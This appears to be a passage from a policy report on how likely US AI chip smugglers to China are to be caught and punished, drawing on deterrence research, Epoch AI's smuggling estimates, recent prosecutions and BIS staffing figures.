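Taxpayers are also easier to police because they file under the same name every year, so what an auditor learns about them stays useful. An established distributor is just as easy to follow because it places similar orders every year. But a front company can disappear after one deal, which makes what officials learned about it much less useful.

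The largest difference is that a foreign state tolerates part of the trade. Selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI, and in 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors offering them on online marketplaces. These resellers can advertise, unlike Americans with undeclared income.

### Who resembles a taxpayer

The table compares the main actors in the chip trade with the people and companies that tax agencies deal with.

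| Actor | Records outside its control | What US authorities can threaten | Closest tax parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server makers | Nvidia's sales records | Large assets and future chip supply | Large company with many employees |
| Established distributors | Records of suppliers and carriers | Assets and future supply | Small firm whose partners keep invoices |
| Data-centre firms | Suppliers' records of the chips, but seldom of the customers | Future supply, sometimes assets | Shop owner with cash customers |
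| Carriers | Shippers' and customs documents | Assets and access to American trade | Bank that handles other people's money |
| Shell companies | Suppliers' records, under a false description | Very little, unless the owners are within reach | Owner of a hidden offshore account |
| Buyers in China | Few that American officials can demand | Very little | Resident of another country |

The tax findings fit server makers and established distributors best. These companies have more to lose than most taxpayers, and somebody else knows what they bought. The findings on paper trails and repeated contact should apply to them fairly well, provided that officials see the records.

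Carriers earn so little from a diverted shipment that a small risk of punishment should be enough to deter them. Suppose a freight company makes $50,000 on the $50 million deal and would face a $100 million fine if it knowingly helped. Its break-even probability is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. But most carriers that move smuggled chips presumably don't know it, and fear of punishment can only make them check the paperwork more carefully.

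A supplier can confirm how many chips a data-centre firm bought, but only the firm knows who uses them. When it comes to chip use, data-centre firms therefore resemble self-employed Danes more than Danish employees.

Shell companies and buyers in China resemble the tax evaders whom audits deter least. A warning letter or an inspection is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company that exists for one transaction, though owners who live in the United States may still fear prison.

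### What one fine teaches other companies

Research on pollution is a closer comparison for server makers, because it covers companies that have fixed sites and deal with a regulator every year. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills broke their limits on two common water pollutants 423 times, and regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

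In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell throughout the state, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. The effect on all mills accounted for a 64% drop, and the fined mill's extra response raised the total only to 67%. By the second year, the effect on all mills had shrunk to a 27% drop. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on any mill.

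Regulators issued about one fine for every 18 violations, so a mill faced a roughly 6% chance of a fine per violation and an expected penalty of less than $3,000, which is very little for a large factory. A fine probably worked by changing what managers expected the regulator to do next, including actions worse than a $48,000 fine. Regulators don't impose fines at random, so some of the drop may also have come from states getting tougher in other ways once they had started to fine.

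The main difference between the mills and smugglers is that the regulator almost always knew about the mills' violations. Mills had to report their own discharges every month, and employees who falsified a report could go to jail. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did. Other mills therefore learned from a fine how likely they were to be punished once a violation was detected. Someone who expects to stay undetected learns much less from such a fine. BIS's large penalties should therefore have the most influence on companies that apply for licences, keep proper files and expect their mistakes to come out.

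Even among established companies, the best enforcement tool may depend on a company's size. In *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, Gray and Shadbegian (2005) found that paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, but more to other enforcement actions. If server makers are similar, a penalty may influence a multinational more than another inspection would.

### Inspections and publicity at work

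Workplace safety research offers some evidence on the effect of inspections themselves. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that regulators had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. A US Department of Labor review rates the study's causal evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know the full list from which regulators had drawn the names and had to choose the comparison group themselves.

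The same three researchers later studied a real lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used between 2001 and 2010 to choose which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that serious injuries at the chosen workplaces fell by only 3% over the year they were chosen and the next three. The result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). OSHA didn't inspect every workplace it chose, and the estimated drop at those it did inspect was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so this may still be good value. But an inspection seems to make a lawful business only slightly more careful, and expecting more from a single end-use check would be optimistic.

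Publicity seems to have a much larger effect. In 2009 OSHA's regional offices adopted a common policy of issuing a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise much alike, so the economist Matthew Johnson could compare what happened around them. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), he estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), conservatively put the number at 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Either effect is large for an agency that, with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of workplaces a year.

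Violations fell by 73% at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. However, the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that employers improved only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions. Workers at a chip distributor are unlikely to strike over a dubious customer in Thailand. Suppliers, lenders and insurers have comparable power over a distributor and might use it after reading about a conviction, but none of these studies tested whether they would.

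### Customs fraud and arms embargoes

Smuggling across a border is harder to observe than an unguarded machine or a polluted river. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, measured it by comparing what Hong Kong reported sending to China with what China reported receiving, for 1,663 products in 1998. Without evasion or errors, the two figures should match. The gap was wider for products that China taxed more heavily, and each additional percentage point of tax was associated with about 3% more evasion. According to NBER's summary of the study, evasion rose especially steeply once the combined tariff and value-added tax passed 34%.

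Fines in China depended on the amount of tax evaded, so the importers' behavior is further evidence against Yitzhaki's model. The importers evidently responded to the size of the reward, and chip smugglers probably do too.

Much of the evasion consisted of declaring a heavily taxed product as a similar one with a lower tax. In 1996 China taxed some kinds of furniture much more than closely related kinds, and the gap in the records was 64% higher for the kinds with the highest rates. In 1997 the government introduced uniform rates for furniture, which nearly removed the reward for cheating, and the difference shrank to about 3%. American licences for the H200 can similarly reduce H200 smuggling, but they don't reduce the reward for smuggling a more powerful chip.

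Arms embargoes resemble the chip controls in another way: sellers in many countries face the same ban, but some home governments enforce it much more strictly than others. In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009) looked for violations by studying how the share prices of 153 arms companies reacted to 18 sudden events that intensified or calmed conflicts in eight countries under UN embargo. Worse fighting should lower the value of a company that obeys the embargo, because it delays the return of lawful sales. If the company is secretly supplying the war, its value should rise, provided that some investors know.

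When fighting worsened, companies based in countries with little corruption lost about 0.4% of their value over three days, while those in highly corrupt countries gained more than 1%. The same pattern appeared in 13 of the 18 events, but not in conflicts without an embargo. The embargoes seem to have restrained companies in the less corrupt countries and enriched some in the more corrupt ones. But these averages can't show whether a company broke the embargo itself or sold to a middleman who did.

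Trade statistics also suggest that it matters who enforces an embargo. *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons* (Baronchelli et al., 2021) found that European Union embargoes reduced the trade by 37%, whereas UN embargoes had no effect. The UN committees that investigate violations have little power and rely on governments to volunteer information, even though those governments may be involved themselves. *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (Bove and Bohmelt, 2021) recounts that in 2005 the UN accused Rwanda and Uganda of routinely violating an embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and both denied it. BIS has much stronger powers than a UN committee, but it also needs help from foreign governments.

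### Where the trade goes when checks tighten

Stricter checks may move smuggling instead of reducing it. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008), a study of Philippine customs, provides the best evidence. The Philippines required goods from nine countries to be inspected before departure but exempted small shipments, and importers exploited the exemption to avoid duty. In 1990 the government lowered the limit for exempt shipments from $5,000 to $2,500 and then to $500. Goods from other countries needed no such inspection, so they served as a comparison.

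Importers made less use of the exemption, as the government had intended. But they sent more goods through duty-free export zones, and the increase equaled 2.7% of all imports from the nine countries. Yang could not rule out that total evasion had stayed the same. The shift was greater for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, which suggests that the new route cost a lot to set up and was profitable only for importers with enough money at stake.

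The same logic applies to chips. Suppose a smuggler gains $12,500 per chip before costs, and the usual route costs $2,000 per chip. Another route costs $3,000 per chip, plus $5 million to set up. All these figures are invented except the gain, which is a 50% markup on a $25,000 chip. The table shows total profits after stricter checks raise the cost of the usual route to $15,000 per chip.

| Smuggler | Usual route, before | Usual route, after | Other route |
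|---|---|---|---|
| 60 chips | $630,000 | Loss of $150,000 | Loss of $4.4 million |
| 2,000 chips | $21 million | Loss of $5 million | $14 million |

The small smuggler gives up. The large one changes routes and loses a third of the profit, but still delivers all 2,000 chips. If there were ten small smugglers for each large one, the stricter checks would have stopped 600 chips out of 2,600, or 23%. Officials who count only the cases on the old route would see no smuggling at all.

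Displacement through another country is the most damaging kind, because the chips still reach China and the controls only add delay and cost. *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2005) shows that the choice of country matters to evaders. Between 1996 and 2001, each additional percentage point of Chinese tariff was associated with a rise of about 0.27 points in the share of goods passing through Hong Kong, although that route had no legal tax advantage. Goods passing through Singapore showed no such pattern, perhaps because of its reputation for low corruption.

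A quarter of a century later, BIS has put Singapore on its list of countries with a higher risk of diversion, so a place that is strict about one trade can still be attractive for another. A ban also doesn't always push trade into neighbouring countries. Baronchelli et al. found no sign that the neighbours of embargoed countries imported more small arms, though trade statistics can miss undeclared weapons. BIS added five countries in November, which is too recent to show whether chip smugglers will go elsewhere.

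Renting servers abroad gives a Chinese developer much the same benefit as owning them, which defeats the wider aim of the controls. It does less damage to the narrower military aim, because the supplier can cut off the service and an army may hesitate to run secret work on a foreign company's machines.

Renting chips may have kept some customers away from smugglers until the November rule closed off much of that option. Morrison Foerster note that the rule's licence requirement applies even to a holder of the chips who took no part in the original sale, so an operator can't escape it by buying from an earlier owner. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of 5 December. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may move training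 to data centres at home and run finished models abroad. That training would require chips in China, and if lawful imports and Chinese manufacturers can't supply enough of them, the rule could raise the price that smugglers get.

A buyer may also turn to something lawful, such as a weaker American chip, a Chinese one, or software that needs less computing. Enforcement has then worked as intended, but the policy's success depends on how good the substitute is. Events in 2025 suggest that buyers do switch. In April the United States restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips over the next three months. When the United States lifted the restriction in July, demand on the grey market seemed to fall, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports, and nobody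 knows whether the smuggling recovered.

A developer with more efficient software may still want as many chips as possible, because the software makes each additional chip more productive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better software has made chips a much weaker point of control. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model for far less than its American rivals charged. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies.

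### Buyers with a state behind them

The buyers who most worry American officials may be impossible to deter. A laboratory working for the Chinese army doesn't have to make a profit on its chips. If the state pays, the laboratory can absorb high prices and the loss of seized shipments. Its staff can also avoid countries that would arrest them. American threats are even less likely to deter the laboratory if Chinese officials approve of the purchase. Chatham House predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

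This is probably right about the buyer, but the buyer also needs someone outside China to obtain the chips. Every diversion case Epoch AI knew of went through middlemen, who run their own risks. If a middleman who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty of F, the gain must be at least p × F ÷ (1 − p) to make the deal worthwhile, where p is the sanction probability. The table uses this formula to show the lowest price, in millions of dollars, at which a risk-neutral middleman would deliver the 2,000 chips that normally cost $50 million.

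| Sanction probability | Middleman who would pay a $100 million fine | Middleman who would also lose a $200 million lawful business |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55 | 66 |
| 25% | 83 | 150 |
| 50% | 150 | 350 |
| 75% | 350 | 950 |

A state could pay any of these prices, but $1 billion would buy it about 36,000 chips from the first middleman at a 5% risk and fewer than 6,000 at a 75% risk. Enforcement can therefore limit how much computing power a buyer gets, even if the buyer never stops trying. There may also be a limit to what Beijing will pay, since it has been restricting H200 imports to favour Chinese chips.

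This reply is weaker if the middleman has little to lose. A shell company from which the authorities could collect only $10 million would accept a 50% risk for a gain of $10 million, so the buyer would pay $60 million instead of $150 million. But the shell company's servers still come, directly or through other middlemen, from a manufacturer or distributor with a real business to lose. If that seller knows about the smuggling, the threat of punishment can stop the deal. If the shell company has deceived the seller, the threat helps only by making the seller check more carefully, and a state can fund a convincing deception. Cadence pleaded guilty over its sales to an alias of a Chinese military university, but only after the exports had taken place.

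The known cases may also exaggerate how much buyers depend on brokers, because reporters and informants may notice a broker looking for customers, while a company that arranges its own supply can keep quiet. Epoch AI assumes that 57 to 96% of smuggled chips pass through grey-market sellers, with a central guess of 82%. Even in the remaining cases, it expects the buyer to typically use a shell company or another go-between to get the chips out of the lawful supply chain.

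## How likely is a chip smuggler to be caught and punished?

Nobody knows how many chip smugglers there are, so the share the authorities catch is also unknown. Researchers have instead estimated how many chips smugglers have brought into China, mostly by scaling up from the cases that became public.

### How researchers estimate the volume

The most detailed attempt to estimate how many chips are smuggled is a model that Epoch AI published in April 2026. It combines an estimate based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain with another based on sales inside China. Its unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

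For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100e, the chips apparently missing at Megaspeed for 111,000, and all the other cases together for about 30,000.

Epoch AI then reduced these numbers, because allegations can be false and a diverted chip may never reach China. It assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It subtracted roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting. It then divided the result by the share of smuggling it thought had become public, with a central guess of 25%.

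At the midpoint of each range, the known cases shrink to about 106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000 = 191,000 H100e, and the discount for inaccurate reporting lowers this to 153,000. Dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's median is lower, at 530,000, because it repeatedly draws random values from every range instead of using midpoints.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers moving 1,600 chips each would have handled 120,000 chips. The model then adds chips that buyers import directly. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025.

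Blending the diversion and resale estimates gives the headline figure of 660,000 H100e, about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The result is close to the resale estimate even though the diversion estimate gets more weight, because averaging two sets of random draws that include some very large values raises the median.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
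| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first row comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by CNAS, a Washington think tank. CNAS modelled smuggling by shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and by working cloud companies that order large quantities and pass some of the chips on. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

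The estimates share much of their reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI took its range for sellers' volumes from CNAS. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025. After the Super Micro charges became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000, and another indictment may lead to a similar increase.

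In September 2026, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025, much as Fisman and Wei did for Hong Kong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is consistent with smuggling because a smuggler would have a reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide it from Chinese customs.

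At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. This figure can't be added to those from the other cases, because it may include some of the same servers. Countries also record goods in transit differently, so part of the gap may not be smuggling. But the comparison doesn't depend on smugglers being caught, and it suggests that estimates in the hundreds of thousands are the right order of magnitude.

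C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found only 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in public records that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $268,000 each, which is slightly more than the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

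### Where the 25% detection rate comes from

Epoch AI's diversion estimate depends more on the detection rate than on any other input. Dividing the 153,000 H100e from the rough calculation by a detection rate of 80% gives 190,000, and dividing it by 10% gives 1.5 million. These figures are close to the ends of Epoch AI's published range for diversion, so most of that range reflects uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI gives the detection rate as 10 to 80% in its main text but 10 to 60% in a note.

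Epoch AI assumed the 25% figure as an input to its model, so the model can't be evidence for it. According to another note, detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud influenced the assumption.

The tax research showed that an average for tax evasion is a poor guide to the risk that a determined evader faces. The corporate-fraud figure comes from *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), which used the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen as a natural experiment. Andersen had audited Enron, an American energy company at the centre of a huge accounting scandal in late 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies used Andersen at the time. They all had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and regulators suddenly had a reason to scrutinise them.

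Dyck and colleagues looked only at frauds that began before the scandal, so companies could not have adjusted to the extra scrutiny. Earlier research had found Andersen's clients no more prone to misreporting than other companies. If so, any difference between the two groups in how often fraud came to light must be due to the scrutiny. Suppose normal scrutiny exposes fraud at 3 companies in 100 and intense scrutiny exposes it at 9 in 100. Normal scrutiny then catches at most a third of the frauds. If intense scrutiny also missed some and the true number was 12, normal scrutiny catches only a quarter.

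The 33% is therefore an upper bound, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 45%. The estimate also depends on what counts as fraud: it was 29% for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 34% for corrected accounts, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases where the regulator took formal action. In a draft of the same study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) concluded that only a quarter of frauds come to light.

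Large public companies have to publish audited accounts, and some investors make money by finding fraud in them. A shell company that buys servers faces neither kind of scrutiny, so its risk of exposure is probably lower. The study also counted companies, whereas Epoch AI applies the rate to computing capacity. If the largest smugglers are the easiest to notice, the authorities could find a big share of the chips while missing most of the smugglers. The study also treated a company as caught once an alleged fraud became public. The cases all settled before a verdict, so the study doesn't measure the chance of punishment.

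Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because one arrest can expose a repeat offender's earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but it isn't enough to determine whether the rate is 15% or 50%.

The resale estimate doesn't use the detection rate, so it can serve as a rough check on it. If 700,000 H100e reached China, the 153,000 in public cases are 22% of the total, close to the 25% detection rate. But the resale range of 230,000 to 2.3 million implies a share anywhere from 7% to 67%, and it is based on reporters' conversations with a few dozen sellers.

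### Why a smuggler's risk isn't 43%

The alleged 282,000 H100e are 43% of the estimated 660,000, but this share doesn't measure a smuggler's chance of getting caught, because the two figures count different chips. The 282,000 includes chips that may never have reached China, which the 660,000 excludes. Using the discounted 153,000 instead lowers the share to 23%, but that result is little more than a restatement of an assumption Epoch AI built into its model.

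Both shares also mix prosecutions with press reports. The Megaspeed figure comes from journalists, and some of the brokers on the list, such as one who calls himself William, are there because they talked to reporters. An article may lead the authorities to a smuggler, but it doesn't mean the smuggler will be prosecuted. The four American prosecutions on the list cover about 144,500 H100e, or 22% of the estimated total. Without the Super Micro case, they cover about 3,500, or 0.5%.

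Because one case dominates, the share of smuggled chips detected is also a poor measure of a smuggler's own risk of being caught. Suppose that one smuggler moves 40,000 chips and forty others move 1,000 each. If the authorities catch only the largest smuggler, they have detected half of the chips but only one smuggler in 41, or 2.4%. The 50% figure would greatly overstate the risk to a small smuggler.

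Epoch AI also leaves out attempts known to have failed. This makes sense for counting chips in China, but it excludes smugglers who were caught, such as those whose shipments were stopped at an airport.

### What happened in the known cases

Prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment on 19 March 2026. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, that most of these went on to China, and that the defendants misled inspectors with false documents and dummy servers. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to Converge Digest. Super Micro isn't a defendant and says it is cooperating.

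The contractor who pleaded guilty on 8 October admitted four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and obstruction of justice. The full $2.5 billion remains an allegation despite the plea. The co-founder who pleaded not guilty was due to stand trial in November, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial has moved to March 2027. The third defendant was a fugitive when the government announced the charges.

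If the scheme began in October 2023, as China Economic Review reports, public charges took 29 months and a guilty plea took three years. A Reuters report by Freifeld (2026), *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, dates the start to 2024, which would shorten both delays a little. BIS had noticed something well before the charges, since Epoch AI reports a long gap between the bureau's hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company and the indictment. The hold could stop further deliveries, but other smugglers probably heard nothing about it, so it could hardly deter them.

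Operation Gatekeeper led to guilty pleas more quickly. According to the Department of Justice, a Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025. The scheme had run from October 2024 to May 2025, so the pleas came about a year after it began, but they became public only in December. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. The group exported or tried to export $160 million worth of chips, which would be 6,400 chips at $25,000 each, so a large part of the trade may have failed or remain unproven.

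The businessman faced up to ten years in prison but agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence, Covering Katy News reported. FOX 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* gave 18 February 2026 as the sentencing date. It is unclear whether the court kept to that date or what sentence it imposed. Other smugglers would learn more from a smuggler's actual prison term than from the legal maximum.

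Prosecutors also charged two other people in the operation. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes them as the chief executive of an IT company in Virginia and the owner of a technology company in New York. Other people's guilty pleas don't prove the charges against these two.

The Janford Realtor case shows that smugglers can get some shipments through before one is stopped. According to the indictment, the group got 400 older A100 chips to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Law enforcement disrupted the next two shipments, which allegedly included ten supercomputers with H100 chips, as well as 50 separate H200 chips. If the indictment is right, the first two successes encouraged the group to try again with much more valuable goods.

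Malaysian officials have repeatedly found servers without publicly identifying the smugglers. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 30 AI servers worth about $12 million on 15 October 2026. According to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), officials called it the fifth case that year linked to one suspected network, with goods worth more than 100 million ringgit (roughly $24 million) seized in total. They had made no arrests by the end of October and would not name the destination, so it isn't certain that the servers were going to China. If a single network lost five shipments and kept going, it must have accepted seizures as a routine business expense.

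### Inquiries that allegedly stalled

A smuggler may also escape punishment because officials drop a case they already have. In *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (CBS News, November 2026), former Commerce Department officials accused the department of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling. They also described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

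On 3 December, CBS News published a second report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). According to the excerpts in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. One former official said that "cases died inside Commerce". Investigators allegedly grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

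These accounts come from insiders, several of whom have left the department, and no court has tested them. Prosecutors did bring the Gatekeeper and Janford cases in late 2025, so enforcement cannot have stopped completely. But this doesn't refute the allegation, since the FBI worked on Gatekeeper and the insiders say investigators turned to the FBI because Commerce was blocking them. An investigation can also stall for ordinary reasons, such as a witness abroad who refuses to talk.

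Congress may soon learn more about the allegations. Political Wire reported on 3 December that Senator Thom Tillis had requested a vote to subpoena Secretary Lutnick, and CBS News lists Lutnick as due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December.

If the allegations are true, BIS detects more smuggling than the public cases suggest but punishes a smaller share of what it detects. Better detection would then do little good until officials were free to pursue what they found. Reports that cases stalled inside Commerce may also lead smugglers to lower their estimate of the risk, even if the inquiries have since resumed.

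### A rough figure for the risk

Nobody has published an estimate of how likely an individual smuggler is to be punished, but the available numbers allow a crude guess. The Super Micro, Gatekeeper, Janford and ALX Solutions cases and the October 2026 arrest in California make five American criminal cases over AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that 20 to 200 sellers were active in China in 2025. If each seller represented one smuggling operation, prosecutors would have charged someone in 2.5% to 25% of the operations, with a geometric mean of about 8%.

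Sellers are an imperfect proxy for smuggling operations, because one large operation may supply a dozen sellers and one seller may buy from several smugglers. Prosecutors may also have brought other cases, and they will probably bring more charges over shipments from 2024 and 2025, given how long the known investigations took. These additional cases could double the figure.

Charges don't guarantee punishment. Of the six people charged in the Super Micro and Gatekeeper cases, two are known to have pleaded guilty and one was a fugitive at last report. Allowing for this, a typical smuggling operation has perhaps a 5% chance of being punished, though 1% or 20% would also fit the evidence. The chance is surely higher for operations as large as the one in the Super Micro case and lower for someone moving a few dozen chips.

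The 5% guess is the risk of punishment over an operation's whole life, so an operation that makes ten deals faces a risk of about 0.5% on each. In the earlier $50 million example, it took a 35% risk to deter a smuggler who would forfeit the gain and pay twice the purchase price. Even if the 5% guess is several times too low, the present risk is far too small to deter anyone with a similar profit and nothing else to lose. A lower risk would deter an established company that could lose its lawful business, and such a company may also be easier to catch.

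### What black-market prices reveal

Smugglers act on their own estimates of the risk, and their prices might reflect those estimates because someone who expects to be punished will want a higher profit. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and the two deals discussed earlier had mark-ups of 28% and 106%.

A risk-neutral smuggler who accepts a deal must believe that the risk of being caught and punished is below the break-even probability. The mark-up therefore puts an upper limit on the risk they perceive. The table shows this limit for two punishments, ignoring costs.

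| Mark-up | Smuggler forfeits the gain and pays twice the purchase price | Smuggler loses only the goods |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 12% | 22% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 106% | 35% | 51% |

A 50% mark-up could come from a smuggler who sees a 20% risk of a heavy fine, or from one who sees a 33% risk of losing the shipment and expects nothing worse. Prices reflect both the size of the feared punishment and its probability, so we can't tell from them which of these risks a smuggler has in mind.

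Much of the mark-up may not be compensation for the risk of punishment. Suppose a $25,000 chip sells in China for $37,500. Suppose also that $4,000 of the $12,500 difference pays for freight, brokers and borrowed money, and $5,000 is due to scarcity, because few smugglers have a supplier and buyers compete for the chips they bring. That leaves $3,500 as payment for risk. If punishment means forfeiture and a $50,000 fine, this would compensate for a risk of 3,500 ÷ 53,500, or about 6.5%, rather than the 20% that the full mark-up seemed to imply.

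Greater fear of punishment and greater demand both raise the price of smuggled chips, but fear reduces the number sold while demand increases it. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling grew from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, when the United States temporarily restricted the H20. Any rise in mark-ups over that period was therefore more likely due to demand, although the estimates are too uncertain to be sure that smuggling grew at all. A better test would be to track prices and volumes in the weeks after the Super Micro indictment. If sellers raised their prices and sold fewer chips, this would suggest that the charges scared them.

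A reseller in Shenzhen has little to fear from the law, so that reseller's margin can hardly be compensation for legal risk. Only the part of the mark-up on smuggled chips that goes to people outside China, or to people who travel or keep money abroad, is useful evidence about deterrence. Published prices rarely show how the participants divided the money.

Rental prices suggest that smugglers once charged only a small premium for risk. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Rents also depend on electricity, wages and how many data centres stand idle, and some of the chips in China had arrived lawfully before the controls. Still, a large premium would probably have raised rents noticeably.

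A risk-neutral smuggler who saw a 5% risk on every deal, with forfeiture and a fine of twice the purchase price, would need a mark-up of only about 11% plus costs. Reported mark-ups are well above that, which could be due to high costs, scarcity, strong risk aversion or an exaggerated fear of getting caught. If exaggerated fear explains much of the difference, the controls deter more smuggling than one would expect from the number of prosecutions, at least until smugglers learn how few of them end up in court.

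## How many people enforce the controls, and how much can they check?

Few chip smugglers end up in court, probably in part because few people are looking for them. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators in 2025, and they cover every kind of dual-use export, from firearms to supercomputers.

Published staff figures differ because they come from different years and count different things. In the table, the figures for 2013 and 2024 come from GAO, those for 2025 from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, and those for 2026 from Kessler's July testimony.

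| What the figure counts | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Funded enforcement positions | Fiscal year 2013 | 171 |
| Funded enforcement positions | Fiscal year 2024 | 247 |
| Enforcement positions with someone in post | September 2024 | 228 |
| Criminal investigators | 2025 | About 150 |
| Officers abroad | 2025 | 12 |
| Funded enforcement positions | Fiscal year 2026 | 299 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | July 2026 | 25 |

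A funded position is a job that Congress has paid for, whether or not anyone holds it. In September 2024, 19 of the 247 enforcement positions were vacant. The other 228 were held by investigators, but also by analysts, who look for suspicious foreign buyers, and by staff of an office that keeps American companies from joining boycotts of Israel. Kessler's 299 are positions too, so fewer than 299 people were probably at work in 2026.

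Funding for BIS enforcement has grown faster than its staff. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that BIS as a whole received $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and $235 million for 2026. Enforcement funding rose 42%, from $86 million to $122 million, while enforcement positions rose 21%. But in March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency money, about a tenth of the bureau's budget. The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* describes objections from senior senators of both parties.

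Staffing totals for the whole bureau can be misleading because much of its earlier growth had nothing to do with export controls. BIS gained 182 positions between 2013 and 2024, but 104 went to a new office that keeps risky foreign technology out of American networks and cars. Enforcement gained 76 positions, and the licensing unit gained one.

### Who has left since 2024

BIS had 101 fewer employees in the first half of 2026 than in 2024, a drop of 19%, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by Transport Topics. This is consistent with GAO's count of 533 employees in September 2024, which would leave about 430 after the losses.

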